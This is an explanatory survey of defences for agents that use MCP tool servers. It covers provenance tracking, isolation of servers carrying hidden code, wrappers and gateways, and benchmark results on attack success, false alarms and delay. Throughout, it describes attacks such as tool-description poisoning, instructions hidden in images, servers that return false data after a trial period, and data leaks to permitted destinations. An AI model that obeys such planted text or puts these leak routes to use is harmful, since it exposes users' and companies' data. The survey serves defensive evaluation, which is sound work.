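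The ledger is necessary because a compromised agent could present a genuine "trusted" record from an unrelated tool and leave out the image. Checking only the presented record allowed this call, while checking the ledger blocked it. The signature matters when an agent passes text to another machine that can't access the ledger.

Yocam and colleagues tested 24 attacks, which combined three ways of hiding text in an image with eight ways of wording or encoding it. Without a defence, all 24 succeeded. A keyword scanner and a second pattern-based filter each missed 15, or 62.5%. Provenance binding blocked all 24, as did a simpler tracker without signatures or a ledger. The signatures and ledger made a difference only when an agent tampered with the labels.

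These results are weaker evidence than they appear. Every attack in the main test passed through a tool on the decode list, and the system blocks critical calls after such a tool has run, so the rule should produce a zero. The researchers also selected the attacks to defeat keyword matching, so 62.5% is a poor estimate of how much a scanner normally misses. The agents ran on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the models people normally use for such work. The 100% result without a defence is therefore a poor guide to how often a current model would obey a hidden instruction, though the model's size doesn't affect the blocking decision, which follows fixed rules.

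The test of legitimate work had only three tasks. The system wrongly blocked one, a payment that used an invoice number read from an image. All three succeeded after the researchers added a step that lets a person or a policy mark a specific value as trusted.

In the ticket example, `get_ticket` returns ordinary text and would not normally be on the decode list, so the system would allow the email with the guide. If the company added `get_ticket` to the list, the system would stop the leak, but it would also block every legitimate reply sent after a ticket was read, until somebody cleared the text. Yocam and colleagues found the same trade-off in a small test. The attack succeeded when they left a decode tool off the list, and the system blocked a legitimate call when they listed a harmless tool.

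A typical check takes under 0.1 milliseconds, which is negligible. It is harder to meet the requirement that the layer handle every tool call and every message between agents, and a wrapper in front of one server cannot do this. The system protects only actions, so a hidden instruction can still distort the summary the user reads.

### Isolating a server that hides malicious code

The rules in the ticket example rely on the server doing only what each call specifies. Aun and colleagues consider a server that does its advertised job but also contains hidden code. In their running example, a tool that extracts text from documents sends them to an outside text-recognition service, which is allowed to receive invoices but not salary data. The hidden code keeps a salary sheet from an earlier call and sends it with the next invoice. The publisher has signed the program, and the service is a permitted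 destination.

They tested this attack against MCPGuard-Dynamic, a Meta tool unrelated to Xing and colleagues' MCP-Guard. MCPGuard-Dynamic uses the Linux kernel to restrict which files a server may open and which network destinations it may contact. In its strongest configurations, it blocked every direct transfer to an unlisted address. It did not stop the salary sheet from being sent in any trial, because it is not designed to control what a server sends to a permitted destination.

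Aun and colleagues' alternative, *germline execution*, limits the data that each running copy of the server receives. Somebody first has to label the data and state which labels each destination may receive. An item *x* may go to a destination *d* only if

labels(*x*) ⊆ clearance(*d*)

This means that the destination must have clearance for every label on the item. The invoice has the label "finance" and the salary sheet has the label "HR". The text-recognition service has clearance only for "finance", and the agent has clearance for both. When a call involves both documents, the system works as follows:

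1. It starts from a clean process that has loaded the server's code but has never held user data.
2. It makes one copy of this process for the text-recognition service and another for the agent. The service's copy receives only the invoice, while the agent's copy receives both documents.
3. It delivers requests to the service only from the service's copy. If hidden code in the agent's copy tries to send the salary sheet, the system withholds the request and records that it differs from the one it delivered.
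4. It deletes both copies after the call, so the server cannot keep anything in memory for later.

Honest servers sometimes need to remember things between calls, and they can do so through storage that the system controls and labels.

The researchers wrote 51 attack cases and ran each three times, for 153 runs. They planted a marker in each protected item and counted a leak if a marker reached a destination not cleared to receive it.

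| Protection | Runs with a leak, of 153 |
|---|---:|
| Signature check | 114 (74.5%) |
| Signature check and labels on results | 108 (70.6%) |
| The above, with limits on files and destinations | 51 (33.3%) |
| The above, with a new process for each call | 15 (9.8%) |
| One disposable copy per call, holding all the data | 9 (5.9%) |
| Separate copies for destinations with different clearances | 0 |

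Separating the copies removed the last nine leaks. Aun and colleagues also prove that hidden code cannot pass data to a destination not cleared to receive it, if the labels are correct, the copies are properly confined and the system itself has no faults. The proof does not cover information a server could leak through the timing of its requests. The researchers designed both the attacks and the defence, so an independent test would be useful.

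To find out whether the system breaks ordinary servers, they made 780 calls to four official MCP servers without changing the servers' code. Every call returned the same output as it did without protection, apart from the current time. The calls took longer, as these median times in milliseconds show:

| Tool or server | Without isolation | With isolation | With copies prepared in advance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
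| `convert_time` | 1.4 | 49.7 | 15.6 |
| `get_current_time` | 1.2 | 47.0 | 11.2 |
| `fetch` (retrieves a web page) | 18.4 | 110.3 | 73.3 |
| SQLite database tools | 1.6–2.0 | 39.0–41.2 | not reported |
| Git code-history tools | 9.6–17.6 | 57.8–74.5 | not reported |

The call to `convert_time` took about 35 times as long, but the added delay was only 48 milliseconds, or 14 milliseconds with a pool of prepared copies. How much the delay matters depends on how many calls a task needs and how long the model takes between them. In a separate test, each extra copy a call needed added about 56 milliseconds. Most calls in the researchers' harmless workload needed only one copy, though a company with many different clearances might need more.

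The system cannot copy a remote server, because the program runs on somebody else's machine, so it must assume that any reply from the server may contain the most sensitive data the server is cleared to receive. Treating replies this way prevented leaks in the test, but it also blocked all three attempts by an honest remote tool to publish something. Ordinary labels blocked only one of the three.

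Germline execution alone would not stop the email with the troubleshooting guide, because that server has no hidden code and the model itself copies the password into the message. The system could label the guide's text as internal, but a separate policy would have to use that label to refuse the email. A harmful call that discloses nothing, such as one that deletes every open ticket, would also go through unless a person or a rule on tools stopped it.

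## Do wrappers hold up in tests?

The evidence for wrappers and similar guards comes in three grades. A *feature list* describes what a product is designed to do. A *maker's own test* adds numbers, but the maker chooses the attacks and the harmless items and decides when to stop tuning. In a *test by others*, people with no stake in the product make those choices.

Xing and colleagues tested their own system, MCP-Guard. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) also tested their own work, a set of defences for language-model applications in general. *Protecting Context and Prompts* reports that these defences achieved 100% detection with no false positives. Rajagopalan works for a security vendor. A perfect score is weaker evidence when the test is small. If a guard raises no false alarm on 50 harmless items, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 6%.

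Independent tests are scarce. In their review of MCP defences, Rostamzadeh and colleagues found that benchmarks mostly measure how often attacks succeed and seldom connect those attacks to defences people can use.

### The evidence for mcp-context-protector

Trail of Bits' announcement of mcp-context-protector lists the wrapper's features but gives no attack success rate, false-positive rate or delay. The company claims that the wrapper works with any MCP server and any compliant host. The developers' tests in the published code confirm that the wrapper follows its own rules, but they don't measure how many attacks it stops.

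Pinning hardly needs testing, because anyone can confirm from the code that the wrapper withholds a changed tool. But only a test can show how often users approve a poisoned description at the first review, or how often the wrapper catches a hostile result with the guardrail the user has chosen.

### Two defences tested by outsiders

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) built *MCPSECBENCH*, a benchmark of 17 attack types, and ran each 15 times on three hosts. The February 2026 version used Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and Cursor 2.3.29 with automatic model selection.

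They then added two defences from other groups. MCIP-Guardian assesses information flows, and Firewalled Agentic Networks (FAN) is a defence for language-model agents in general. Both check an agent's activity while it runs, though neither works like mcp-context-protector.

The researchers tested the defences on the 11 attacks that at least one defence had shown some ability to detect. This selection favours the defences, because it leaves out attacks such as intercepting network traffic between client and server. Even so, MCIP-Guardian stopped only 17.9% of the attacks on average, and FAN stopped 28.9%.

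These averages seem to count only attacks that the defence itself caught. On Claude Desktop, MCIP-Guardian reduced the success rate of a data-theft attack from 100% to 0%, yet Yang and colleagues credit it with stopping 4.4% of such attacks across the three hosts. They suggest that the defences also made the models more likely to refuse by themselves. The overall change in attack success is therefore worth calculating too. The following averages come from the published rates for the 11 attacks:

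| Host | No defence | With MCIP-Guardian | With FAN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Desktop, Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.7% | 30.9% | 29.7% |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 53.9% | 33.3% |
| Cursor 2.3.29 | 72.1% | 72.1% | 48.5% |

On Cursor, MCIP-Guardian made no difference on average. Some attacks succeeded less often with it, but others succeeded more often. For example, an attack that confuses the model about which tool to use succeeded in 6 of 15 runs without MCIP-Guardian and 11 of 15 with it. With so few runs, that increase could be due to chance.

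The averages also hide both defences' weakness against tool poisoning, which matters a great deal for wrappers. The benchmark's tool poisoning attack succeeded in every run on all three hosts, both without a defence and with FAN. With MCIP-Guardian, it succeeded in every run on two hosts and in 13 of 15 runs with GPT-4.1. Both defences did best against prompt injection in content the agent reads, but that attack had succeeded in at most a third of runs without them. Without a defence, it had never succeeded with GPT-4.1, but the model had never refused it either, so those runs had failed for technical reasons.

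Yang and colleagues ran no harmless tasks, so they report no false-positive rate. They found that MCIP-Guardian raised the average cost of a round of testing on Cursor from $0.11 to $0.46. The success rates date from early 2026 and may not apply to current hosts, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

### A layered defence tested by its makers

*Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2025) combines three checks. A digital signature detects changes to a tool description after registration. A second language model checks whether each description is safe before it enters the agent's context. Fixed rules block risky patterns while the agent runs.

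The paper first appeared in December 2025, but the results below come from a revised version, which lists the models as GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and "LLaMA-3.5". The entry on the first version in Promptfoo's attack catalogue lists GPT-4 instead of GPT-5.3, so figures from the two versions should not be mixed. According to the entry, the findings have not been independently verified.

The researchers wrote six office tools themselves, including a document search, an email tool and a file reader. For each tool they prepared a normal description and a subtly altered one. The altered text contained no open command to steal anything. It merely encouraged the model to include information about employees or users, supposedly for accuracy or verification. The team then measured each check separately and all three together:

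| Defence | Unsafe tool calls | Attacks blocked | Harmless calls blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 36% | 41% | 7% |
| Signature | 29% | 49% | 9% |
| Fixed rules | 27% | 53% | 14% |
| Second model | 22% | 64% | 19% |
| All three | 15% | 74% | 22% |

The full defence cut unsafe calls by more than half, but it tripled the share of harmless calls blocked. If 10 out of 1,000 calls involved an attack, the defence would prevent about 2 unsafe calls and block about 150 more harmless ones.

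Some false alarms are hard to avoid with attacks this subtle, because honest developers also write that a tool includes relevant context or verifies something automatically. Jamshidi and colleagues collected 420 public tool descriptions and found wording they considered risky in about a quarter.

The paper's numbers are not always consistent. The false-positive rate for the second model alone is 28.2% in one table and about 19% in two others. The paper also reports a "task success" rate, but in every row this is exactly 100% minus the false-positive rate, so it is not a separate measure of whether the agent finished its work. In a test of tool poisoning alone, the signature check raised the share of blocked attacks from 41.2% to 47.0%. This small improvement may be noise, since a signature check cannot detect a description that was poisoned before it was signed.

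Jamshidi and colleagues also searched for wording in the user's request that would make tool poisoning more effective, making up to 50 attempts per task and model. With GPT-5.3, the share of attacks blocked fell from 60% to 45%. They don't report this figure for the three checks together. A malicious server cannot normally rewrite the user's request, so this was not quite a test of an attacker who knows the defence.

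### Servers that turn after a period of good behaviour

The attacks described so far put hostile instructions into text that the model reads. A server can also do harm by returning false data. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, August 2026) tested servers that return correct results for a set number of calls and then start returning false ones.

Suppose a company tries out a server for share prices, finds every price correct, and approves the server. Later, an analyst asks for one company's share price, and the server returns the real price of another. The tool's name, description and schema have not changed.

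A scanner run before installation finds nothing because the server has not yet done anything wrong, and pinning has no change to detect. Even a guardrail that checks every result would probably let the price through, since the result contains only a plausible number and no instruction.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues prepared 360 tasks in finance, navigation, web browsing and code repositories. The agent could make up to 15 tool calls per session, and the server turned malicious partway through. They counted only sessions in which the agent received a manipulated result. An attack succeeded if the agent's final answer adopted the server's false value, and failed if the agent answered correctly or pointed out the manipulation.

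The attacks succeeded in 69.5% of these sessions, with rates of 60.2% for GPT-5, 69.2% for o4-mini, 69.5% for Qwen3.5 Flash, 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, 73.8% for Grok-4.3 and 74.1% for GPT-4.1. The GPT and o4-mini versions date from 2025, but Shaikh and Montaruli also tested Claude Opus 4.8 in their July 2026 test, where only 1.5% of attacks succeeded against it. The two tests measure different abilities, because a model can learn to refuse a suspicious instruction but often has no way to check whether a share price is right.

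Attempts to make agents reveal secrets mostly failed, which fits this explanation. One exception was an attack that collected information in small pieces over many calls. It succeeded in 54.8% of the sessions counted for Claude Opus 4.8, though the sample was small.

### How SHIELD looks for a change in behaviour

The same researchers built SHIELD, a guard that inspects a server's results on their way to the agent. It learns what is normal from the early calls and compares later results with them. It has three tiers:

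1. The *structural* tier looks for missing or suspicious parts. It flags an empty result if earlier results had content, a field that has suddenly lost its value, or a reply that leaves out the item the agent asked about.
2. The *statistical* tier compares numbers, fields, record counts and timing with those of the early calls. For numbers it uses the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the earlier values. If half of the earlier prices lay between $98 and $102, this range is $4, and a price many times $4 away from the others would raise a flag.
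3. The *semantic* tier sends the result to a language model, along with an earlier result, the agent's task and the name of the requested item. The model classes the result as clean, suspicious or compromised.

If a flag is serious enough, SHIELD withholds the result and sends the agent an error. The headline results use only the first two tiers, so they don't show how much the language model would add.

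SHIELD reduced the overall attack success rate from 69.5% to 42.7%. Its effect varied with the kind of falsification:

| What the server does after it turns | Without SHIELD | With SHIELD |
|---|---:|---:|
| Returns real data about the wrong item | 90.6% | 74.0% |
| Reverses the meaning of a result | 87.9% | 38.3% |
| Changes values gradually | 77.1% | 40.5% |
| Removes warnings about how to handle data | 90.8% | 43.1% |
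| Fakes a partial loss of access and omits restrictions | 94.3% | 40.0% |

Real data about the wrong item is hardest to catch because the numbers are in a normal range and consistent with each other. SHIELD also did little for code repositories, where the attack success rate fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%. Repository results are large and varied, so the early calls don't show well what is normal.

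When a server stopped supplying data, the attack almost always counted as a success, even with SHIELD. The guard can detect the empty result and halt the agent, but it cannot recover the missing data. Halting quickly with a clear reason is still better than letting the agent keep retrying, but the attack success rate doesn't reflect this benefit.

SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest results. If false alarms were independent, a session of 15 honest calls would have about a 70% chance of at least one. SHIELD classified 66.2% of results correctly on average, though the paper gives no single detection rate. For an attack that imitates a failure in software the server depends on, it classified only 24.5% correctly.

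Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that a server's period of good behaviour makes agents less cautious. Their results don't establish this, because they report no comparison with servers that falsify results from the first call. A model that cannot check a share price might accept a false one just as readily on the first call. Delaying the false results clearly helps an attacker get past a trial period, but it is not known whether the delay also affects the model.

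The delay also helps SHIELD, because it judges later results against the earlier honest ones. A server that lied from the start would corrupt that baseline. An attacker who knew how SHIELD works could change the data slowly enough to stay below its thresholds, which the researchers leave to future work to test. SHIELD would not have helped against postmark-mcp, which the paper cites as a real case of misplaced trust, because that server's blind copies never appeared in the results it returned.

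### When a test's labels decide its outcome

In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) describe how their earlier study of poisoned tool descriptions measured the wrong thing, even though its test ran thousands of times without a fault.

Researchers gave four small open models a set of simulated tools, such as a weather service, a store of internal notes and an outbox for messages. In some runs the tool descriptions were clean, and in others they were poisoned with instructions to forward data. The results looked convincing at first because attacks succeeded only in the runs with poisoned descriptions.

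The program that graded the runs had produced this pattern. Before it could record a successful attack, it checked whether the run carried the label "poisoned". If it did, and the agent had used at least two tools, the program could count an attack even if the user had asked for exactly those two calls:

| What the agent did | Label of the run | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Used two tools as the user had asked | Clean | Harmless |
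| Used the same two tools as the user had asked | Poisoned | Successful attack |

A clean run could never receive the attack grade, whatever the agent did. The study's apparent conclusion was therefore built into its grading.

Ahmed and Abbas regraded the runs by what the agent had done and what the user had authorised. Of 70 cases that had originally been graded as successful or attempted attacks, 58 were ordinary completed tasks. They confirmed three cases in which protected data had reached the outbox without permission, and one of unauthorised forwarding. All four involved Qwen2.5-7B, a small model.

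The number of runs was also misleading. The study had 10,200 runs, but the models always gave the same answer to the same input, so most runs were exact copies. There were only 180 distinct requests, built from 15 task set-ups. The test could not interpret the output from 84 of these requests, including all 45 for one model. Unreadable answers don't show that a model resisted an attack, but a careless count could treat them as if they did.

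Another fault would have ruined any comparison of defences. The researchers had recorded some runs as protected by a defence that never reached the models. The prompts and outputs were identical with and without it.

Ahmed and Abbas propose checking for the grading fault by changing only the label on a record of the agent's behaviour and grading it again. If the grade changes, the test is partly measuring its own label. A test that passes this simple check can still be unsound, because its rules for what counts as an attack may be wrong. Two reviewers who did not know the labels agreed with each other on all 96 cases they read, but differed from the new automatic grades on four.

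One of Jamshidi and colleagues' measures counts a choice as malicious whenever the agent selects a tool with an altered description, even if the tool works as before. They define an unsafe call only as one in a set of unsafe actions, and they do not list the set. Readers therefore cannot tell how many of the calls behind the 36% and the 15% would have harmed anyone.

### What a convincing test would need

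A convincing test would run real tools and check directly for harm, as Shaikh and Montaruli did for undefended agents. The same set-up would work with a wrapper, as long as the testers confirmed that the traffic had passed through it.

The test would also need harmless tasks, run with and without the wrapper, to show how often the wrapper prevents an agent from finishing its work. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of harmless tasks go wrong, testers would need about 300 tasks with no failures, and these would have to be different tasks rather than repeated runs of one.

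Tests should use attackers who know how the defence works and have time to adapt. Against a pinning wrapper, they would put the hostile text in the first version of a description or in a tool result. Against SHIELD, they would change the data slowly.

People other than the makers should run the test and publish the exact versions of the model, the host and the wrapper. Yang and colleagues' benchmark lets other researchers add defences, so it could be a starting point for testing mcp-context-protector. It would need harmless tasks, as well as human participants for the approval step. Testers would have to give the participants a mix of honest and poisoned servers and count how many poisoned ones they approve.

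## How much do wrappers slow agents down?

A message takes slightly longer to arrive when a wrapper relays it, and longer still if the wrapper checks its contents. A false alarm can also stop the task until somebody reviews it. For a task that the agent does finish, the added time is roughly

added time = checks at connection + calls × (relay time + check time) + false alarms × review time

Guards that use a language model also cost money, because providers charge by the *token*, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. Some false alarms also keep the agent from finishing its task, and measurements of delay in milliseconds don't include those failures.

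### Relaying and fixed rules

A gateway that only relays calls adds little delay. *Cartograph* (2026) compares calls to a local server with and without a gateway and finds a difference of about 5 milliseconds, or 0.8%. The percentage is this low because every call started a new server process, which took about 650 milliseconds with or without the gateway. The test had only ten trials.

Kumar, Girdhar and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Guardian*, measured relaying and checking together. Their middleware, which is unrelated to eqtylab's gateway of the same name, checks the caller's access token, limits the number of calls, searches each call's arguments for suspicious patterns and keeps a log. They ran it with a simple weather server on a virtual machine with eight processor cores and Python 3.12, and timed calls to `get_forecast`:

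| | Without MCP Guardian | With MCP Guardian | Added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Median call | 25.1 ms | 28.9 ms | 3.8 ms (15%) |
| 95th percentile | 32.4 ms | 36.7 ms | 4.3 ms (13%) |

The 95th percentile is the time within which 95% of calls finished, so the middleware delayed the slower calls about as much as the typical one. Kumar and colleagues attribute the delay to looking up tokens, updating the call counter, matching patterns and writing the log. The middleware overrides the function that invokes a tool, so the test probably didn't include any delay from a separate relay process.

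The middleware runs only a narrow set of checks in these 3.8 milliseconds. Its pattern search covers the arguments that the agent sends, such as a command to delete files, but not tool descriptions or results. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that the middleware cannot fully protect against a compromised server. Its rate limit can delay an agent far more than its checks do. At five calls a minute, the limit they give as an example, a task with 50 calls would take more than eight minutes.

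Other fixed checks take a similar amount of time:

- *Security Assessment and Mitigation Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) reports 15.4 milliseconds for a series of pattern and feature checks on an ordinary laptop without a graphics processor.
- *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) adds cryptographic proof of origin to MCP messages. This takes a median of 8.3 milliseconds for a message when the certificate is new and 2.4 milliseconds once the client has stored it.
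- *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tests a controller that applies a policy to each workflow and records it. The work outside the MCP calls took 0.13 milliseconds per workflow, compared with 0.01 without the controller. Memory was the greater cost, because the controller never discarded its records and had accumulated 10,003 log entries after a thousand workflows.

A model's response typically takes between half a second and 30 seconds, according to *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026). A user is therefore unlikely to notice any of these delays.

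### One comparison per session or one judgement per result

Pinning adds even less delay. The wrapper compares the tool list with the approved one when the connection starts, and again only if the server announces a change. For each call, it only looks up the tool's approval.

Trail of Bits has not published timings for its wrapper. In the Cartograph test, opening an MCP connection and fetching the tool list took about 250 milliseconds. Even if the wrapper had to repeat both steps, it would add about a quarter of a second per session, plus a few milliseconds at most to compute the hashes.

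A guardrail for tool results has to check each one before the agent can continue. A fast classifier adds little delay, but if a language model is the judge, the agent waits for a second model every time it uses a tool. Xing and colleagues' guard took 1.8 milliseconds for its pattern stage, but about half a second on average with GPT-4o-mini as the final judge.

The following sums are for a task with 50 calls. Aun and colleagues measured the 48 milliseconds for running a simple time-conversion tool in isolation. The one second for a judge and the two minutes for a person are assumptions.

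| What the guard adds | Each time | Total for the task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Comparing the tool list once (generous estimate) | 250 ms | 0.25 s |
| MCP Guardian's checks on every call | 3.8 ms | 0.19 s |
| Isolation for every call | 48 ms | 2.4 s |
| A model judging every result | 1 s | 50 s |
| A person reviewing one false alarm | 2 min | 120 s |

If the agent's own model needs five seconds to choose each call, the unguarded task takes a little over four minutes. Isolation makes it about 1% longer and the judge about 20% longer. If the judge also raises one false alarm, the total delay is 170 seconds, or 68%, most of it spent waiting for the person.

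### What model judges cost in practice

The usual way to reduce the delay a judge adds is to call it less often. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a guard that first has a model turn the user's request into exact permissions. If the user asks to pay a certain company $100, the guard permits one $100 payment to that company. The guard then uses fixed rules to check each call against the permissions, and sends a call to a judge only if the permissions don't cover it.

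In a test with Llama 3.3 70B, judging every call made tasks take 3.6 times as long as with no defence. With ToolFence, they took 1.8 times as long as with no defence, because it made 0.9 judgements per task instead of 2.8. ToolFence was also slightly safer, with an attack success rate of 5.1% compared with 7.0%. But it needs the user's request to write the permissions, and an MCP wrapper in front of one server doesn't have that request.

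Judging only the calls that change something also saves time. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tests a guard that does this. It needed 0.91 extra model calls per conversation on average and never more than six. A guard that used only fixed rules needed none, but somebody first had to translate the company's policy into rules by hand. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent, that guard blocked only 3 of the 232 calls it checked.

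*AgentBouncer* (2026) increased the average time per task from 60 seconds to 108 and the cost of the models by 38%. It protects a coding agent at the level of the operating system, so it checks much more than tool calls. It has to make a decision each time a program opens a file, starts another program or contacts a web address, and a programming task required 28,167 of these decisions on average. A preset list of 60 permissions and a store of earlier decisions settled nearly all of them. Only 7.8 per task went to a judge, which took 3.3 seconds for each.

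Without the list and the store, the judge would have needed about 25 hours per task. AgentSentinel, another guard in the same test, made 63.7 model calls per task and increased the running time by 356%, to about four and a half times the original.

Short running times can be misleading. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents with a guard called Progent took less than 80% as long as they did without it, but this was because the guard ended many tasks early. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that agents with classifier filters were sometimes faster than agents without them, in this case because the filters removed suspicious text and left the model less to read. A fair comparison of speed therefore has to include how many tasks the agents completed.

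### Tasks lost to false alarms

The AgentBouncer test also shows that a guard can keep an agent from doing much of its useful work. When nobody was attacking it, the agent solved 71.5% of the programming tasks without a guard, but 1.2% (one of 85) when Meta's Llama Guard 4 checked every tool call. Llama Guard blocked 71.6% of the harmless calls, including many that wrote files or ran scripts, which most programming work requires.

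Comparing only running times can miss how much a wrapper hinders an agent. AgentSpec, a guard with fixed rules, added almost no time but blocked 25.9% of the harmless calls. One of its rules blocked every use of the Python interpreter, so the agent had to submit mostly untested code, and it solved 63.5% of the tasks.

How a guard blocks an action also affects how much it disrupts the agent's work. AgentBouncer raised a false alarm on 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of harmless calls failed as a result. It usually refused a single file access, and the command continued without that access. For example, a command that lists files can show a user's number if it isn't allowed to look up the name. With AgentBouncer, the agent solved 72.9% of its tasks, about as many as without a guard. When an MCP wrapper withholds a whole tool result, the agent has no partial answer to work with.

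For a wrapper that checks every result, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

where *f* is the false-positive rate and *n* is the number of results. The formula assumes that alarms occur independently. At a rate of 2%, a task with 50 harmless results has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm and produces one on average. At 0.2%, the chance is about 10%.

The two minutes in the earlier sum are only enough if a person is at the computer, notices the alarm, opens a terminal and reads the result straight away. If that person is in a meeting for an hour, the task waits until they return. People who are tired of alarms may review them faster, but they may also miss attacks. Reducing the false-positive rate will therefore often save more time than making the check faster.

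### How a gateway presents its tools

The tool list itself can slow an agent down. On each turn, when the model has to decide what to do next, most agents resend it every tool's name, description and schema. In *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026), this takes about 47,300 tokens a turn for a made-up set of 120 tools. Over 50 turns, that would be almost 2.4 million tokens, though many providers charge less for text they have recently processed. The time per task grows more slowly than the list. When *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) tripled the tools in a simulated office from 24 to 72, a guarded agent's time per task rose from 20.7 to 29.5 seconds.

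A wrapper in front of one server hardly changes how much context the tool definitions take up, but a gateway in front of many servers can. A *flattened* gateway shows the model the tools of all its servers in one list. A *hierarchical* gateway shows the model only a few tools for finding other tools. To book a flight, for example, an agent searches for flight tools, requests the details of one and then calls it. The definitions of all the other tools stay out of the context.

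*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven gateways in their default settings. AgentCore, Agentgateway, LiteLLM and Lunar MCPX are flattened, while Enkrypt, Strata and Bifrost are hierarchical. The study used three agents: GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's Agents SDK (a library for building agents), and GPT-5.1 with OpenClaw (a personal agent).

The main test had 150 harmless tasks in customer management, finance and travel, and 300 tasks with attacks. To imitate a large company, the researchers added 0, 500, 1,000 or 1,500 tools unrelated to the task. They took these from a collection of 11,118 real tool definitions, but calling one only returned an error. A program checked the final state of the simulated environment, for example whether a booking existed. Because of the cost, each test ran only once.

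### Task success, time and tokens

The average share of harmless tasks that the agents completed was as follows:

| Agent | Gateways | No added tools | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1, Agents SDK | Flattened | 75.3% | 75.0% | 72.0% | 65.3% |
| | Hierarchical | 47.5% | 41.1% | 42.9% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.4, Agents SDK | Flattened | 87.2% | 87.2% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| | Hierarchical | 85.1% | 86.0% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
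| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | Flattened | 86.7% | 88.4% | 82.9% | 80.7% |
| | Hierarchical | 71.8% | 68.2% | 70.5% | 68.0% |

GPT-5.1 often skipped the tool search and called tools that did not exist, or wrote faulty code for Bifrost, which has the model call tools through short programs. With Enkrypt and the Agents SDK, it completed only 23.3% of the tasks even with no added tools, while GPT-5.4 completed 86.7% with the same gateway. For a company whose agents run on a weaker model, the work lost by choosing a hierarchical gateway could therefore far outweigh the time saved.

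With GPT-5.4, the flattened gateways were 2.1 percentage points ahead with no added tools and 2.3 points behind with 1,500. Both differences are small, given that the margin of error for one gateway in a single run of 150 tasks is nearly six points. The flattened gateways also varied a good deal, with Lunar MCPX falling from 89.3% to 78.0% while Agentgateway stayed at about 87%.

The differences in time and tokens are much clearer. These are the averages for GPT-5.4:

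| | Flattened | Hierarchical |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time per task, no added tools | 20.8 s | 30.1 s |
| Time per task, 1,500 added tools | 64.1 s | 38.7 s |
| Tokens per turn, no added tools | 8,300 | 9,100 |
| Tokens per turn, 1,500 added tools | 233,300 | 12,600 |

The flattened gateways were faster when the tool list was short, because the model could call the right tool without using extra turns to search for it. When the list included 1,500 irrelevant tools, processing all their definitions on every turn took longer than searching. The hierarchical gateways became faster somewhere between 500 and 1,000 added tools.

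Forwarding did not cause the slowdown. A tool call through a flattened gateway took about 0.6 seconds however many tools the researchers added. Among the hierarchical gateways, Strata took about 0.2 seconds per call and Bifrost about 0.1. Enkrypt's time rose from 2.6 to 5.4 seconds because it returned very long lists when the agent searched.

AgentCore offers a search tool in addition to the full list of tools, but the agents used it in only 31 of 5,400 runs. Searching would have saved nothing, because the model had already received every tool's definition.

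The times in GatewayBench only compare the two ways of presenting tools. They don't show how much delay a gateway adds, because GatewayBench reports no runs without one.

### Why the hierarchical gateways resisted poisoned tools better

Half of the 300 attacks were direct, which means that the harmful instruction was in the user's own request. The other half were indirect. Of these, 102 placed the instruction in the tools offered to the agent and 48 in the data that tools returned. With no added tools, the average attack success rates were:

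| Agent | Gateways | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1, Agents SDK | Flattened | 76.5% | 60.5% |
| | Hierarchical | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4, Agents SDK | Flattened | 44.2% | 47.2% |
| | Hierarchical | 44.7% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | Flattened | 49.2% | 42.5% |
| | Hierarchical | 39.8% | 15.6% |

Zheng and colleagues attribute the low rates for GPT-5.1 with the Agents SDK and hierarchical gateways to poor tool use, because that agent also failed more than half of its harmless tasks.

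GPT-5.4 allows a fairer comparison because it completed about as many tasks with either kind of gateway, even during indirect attacks (58.0% with flattened gateways and 60.0% with hierarchical ones). Direct attacks succeeded equally often with both, as expected, since a gateway doesn't handle the user's request. Average success rates for attacks in returned data were within about three points of each other. The gap came from attacks using poisoned tools, which succeeded in 53.9% of cases with flattened gateways and about 31% with hierarchical ones.

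A flattened gateway puts every poisoned description into the context before the agent does anything, which makes line jumping possible. A hierarchical gateway gives the model a tool's description only if the agent's search returns that tool, so many poisoned descriptions never reach the model.

The hierarchical gateways differed from one another almost as much as the two groups did. With GPT-5.4, tool-poisoning attacks succeeded in about 20% of cases on Bifrost, 33% on Strata and 41% on Enkrypt. Bifrost shortens the descriptions in its listings to save tokens, which sometimes cut off the attack text. An attacker who knew this could write a shorter text, so Bifrost's rate might rise.

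GatewayBench tests how gateways present tools. It doesn't test a text guardrail. The hierarchical gateways' advantage doesn't come from recognising attacks, so if the agent looks up a poisoned tool, the gateway can still deliver the hostile description to the model.

Hierarchical gateways also make pinning harder. A wrapper between the host and such a gateway would receive a tool list containing only the search tools, and that list would not change when a server behind the gateway rewrote a description. The new text would arrive in a search result, so the wrapper would have to run a guardrail on every lookup, adding delay each time. A wrapper between the gateway and the server would still receive the original tool list and could pin it as usual.

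## Where should the guard sit?

A guard's position determines which text it can inspect and which actions it can stop. Besides the wrapper, it could sit in the model, the host application, the protocol or the registry (the catalogue or package store where users get servers).

| Place | Information available there | What it can enforce | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The user's request and all descriptions and results in the context | Nothing with certainty, since training only makes refusal more likely | The model's developer |
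| Host | The conversation, every server's tool list, every call and result | Approval requests, pinning, blocked calls | The maker of the host |
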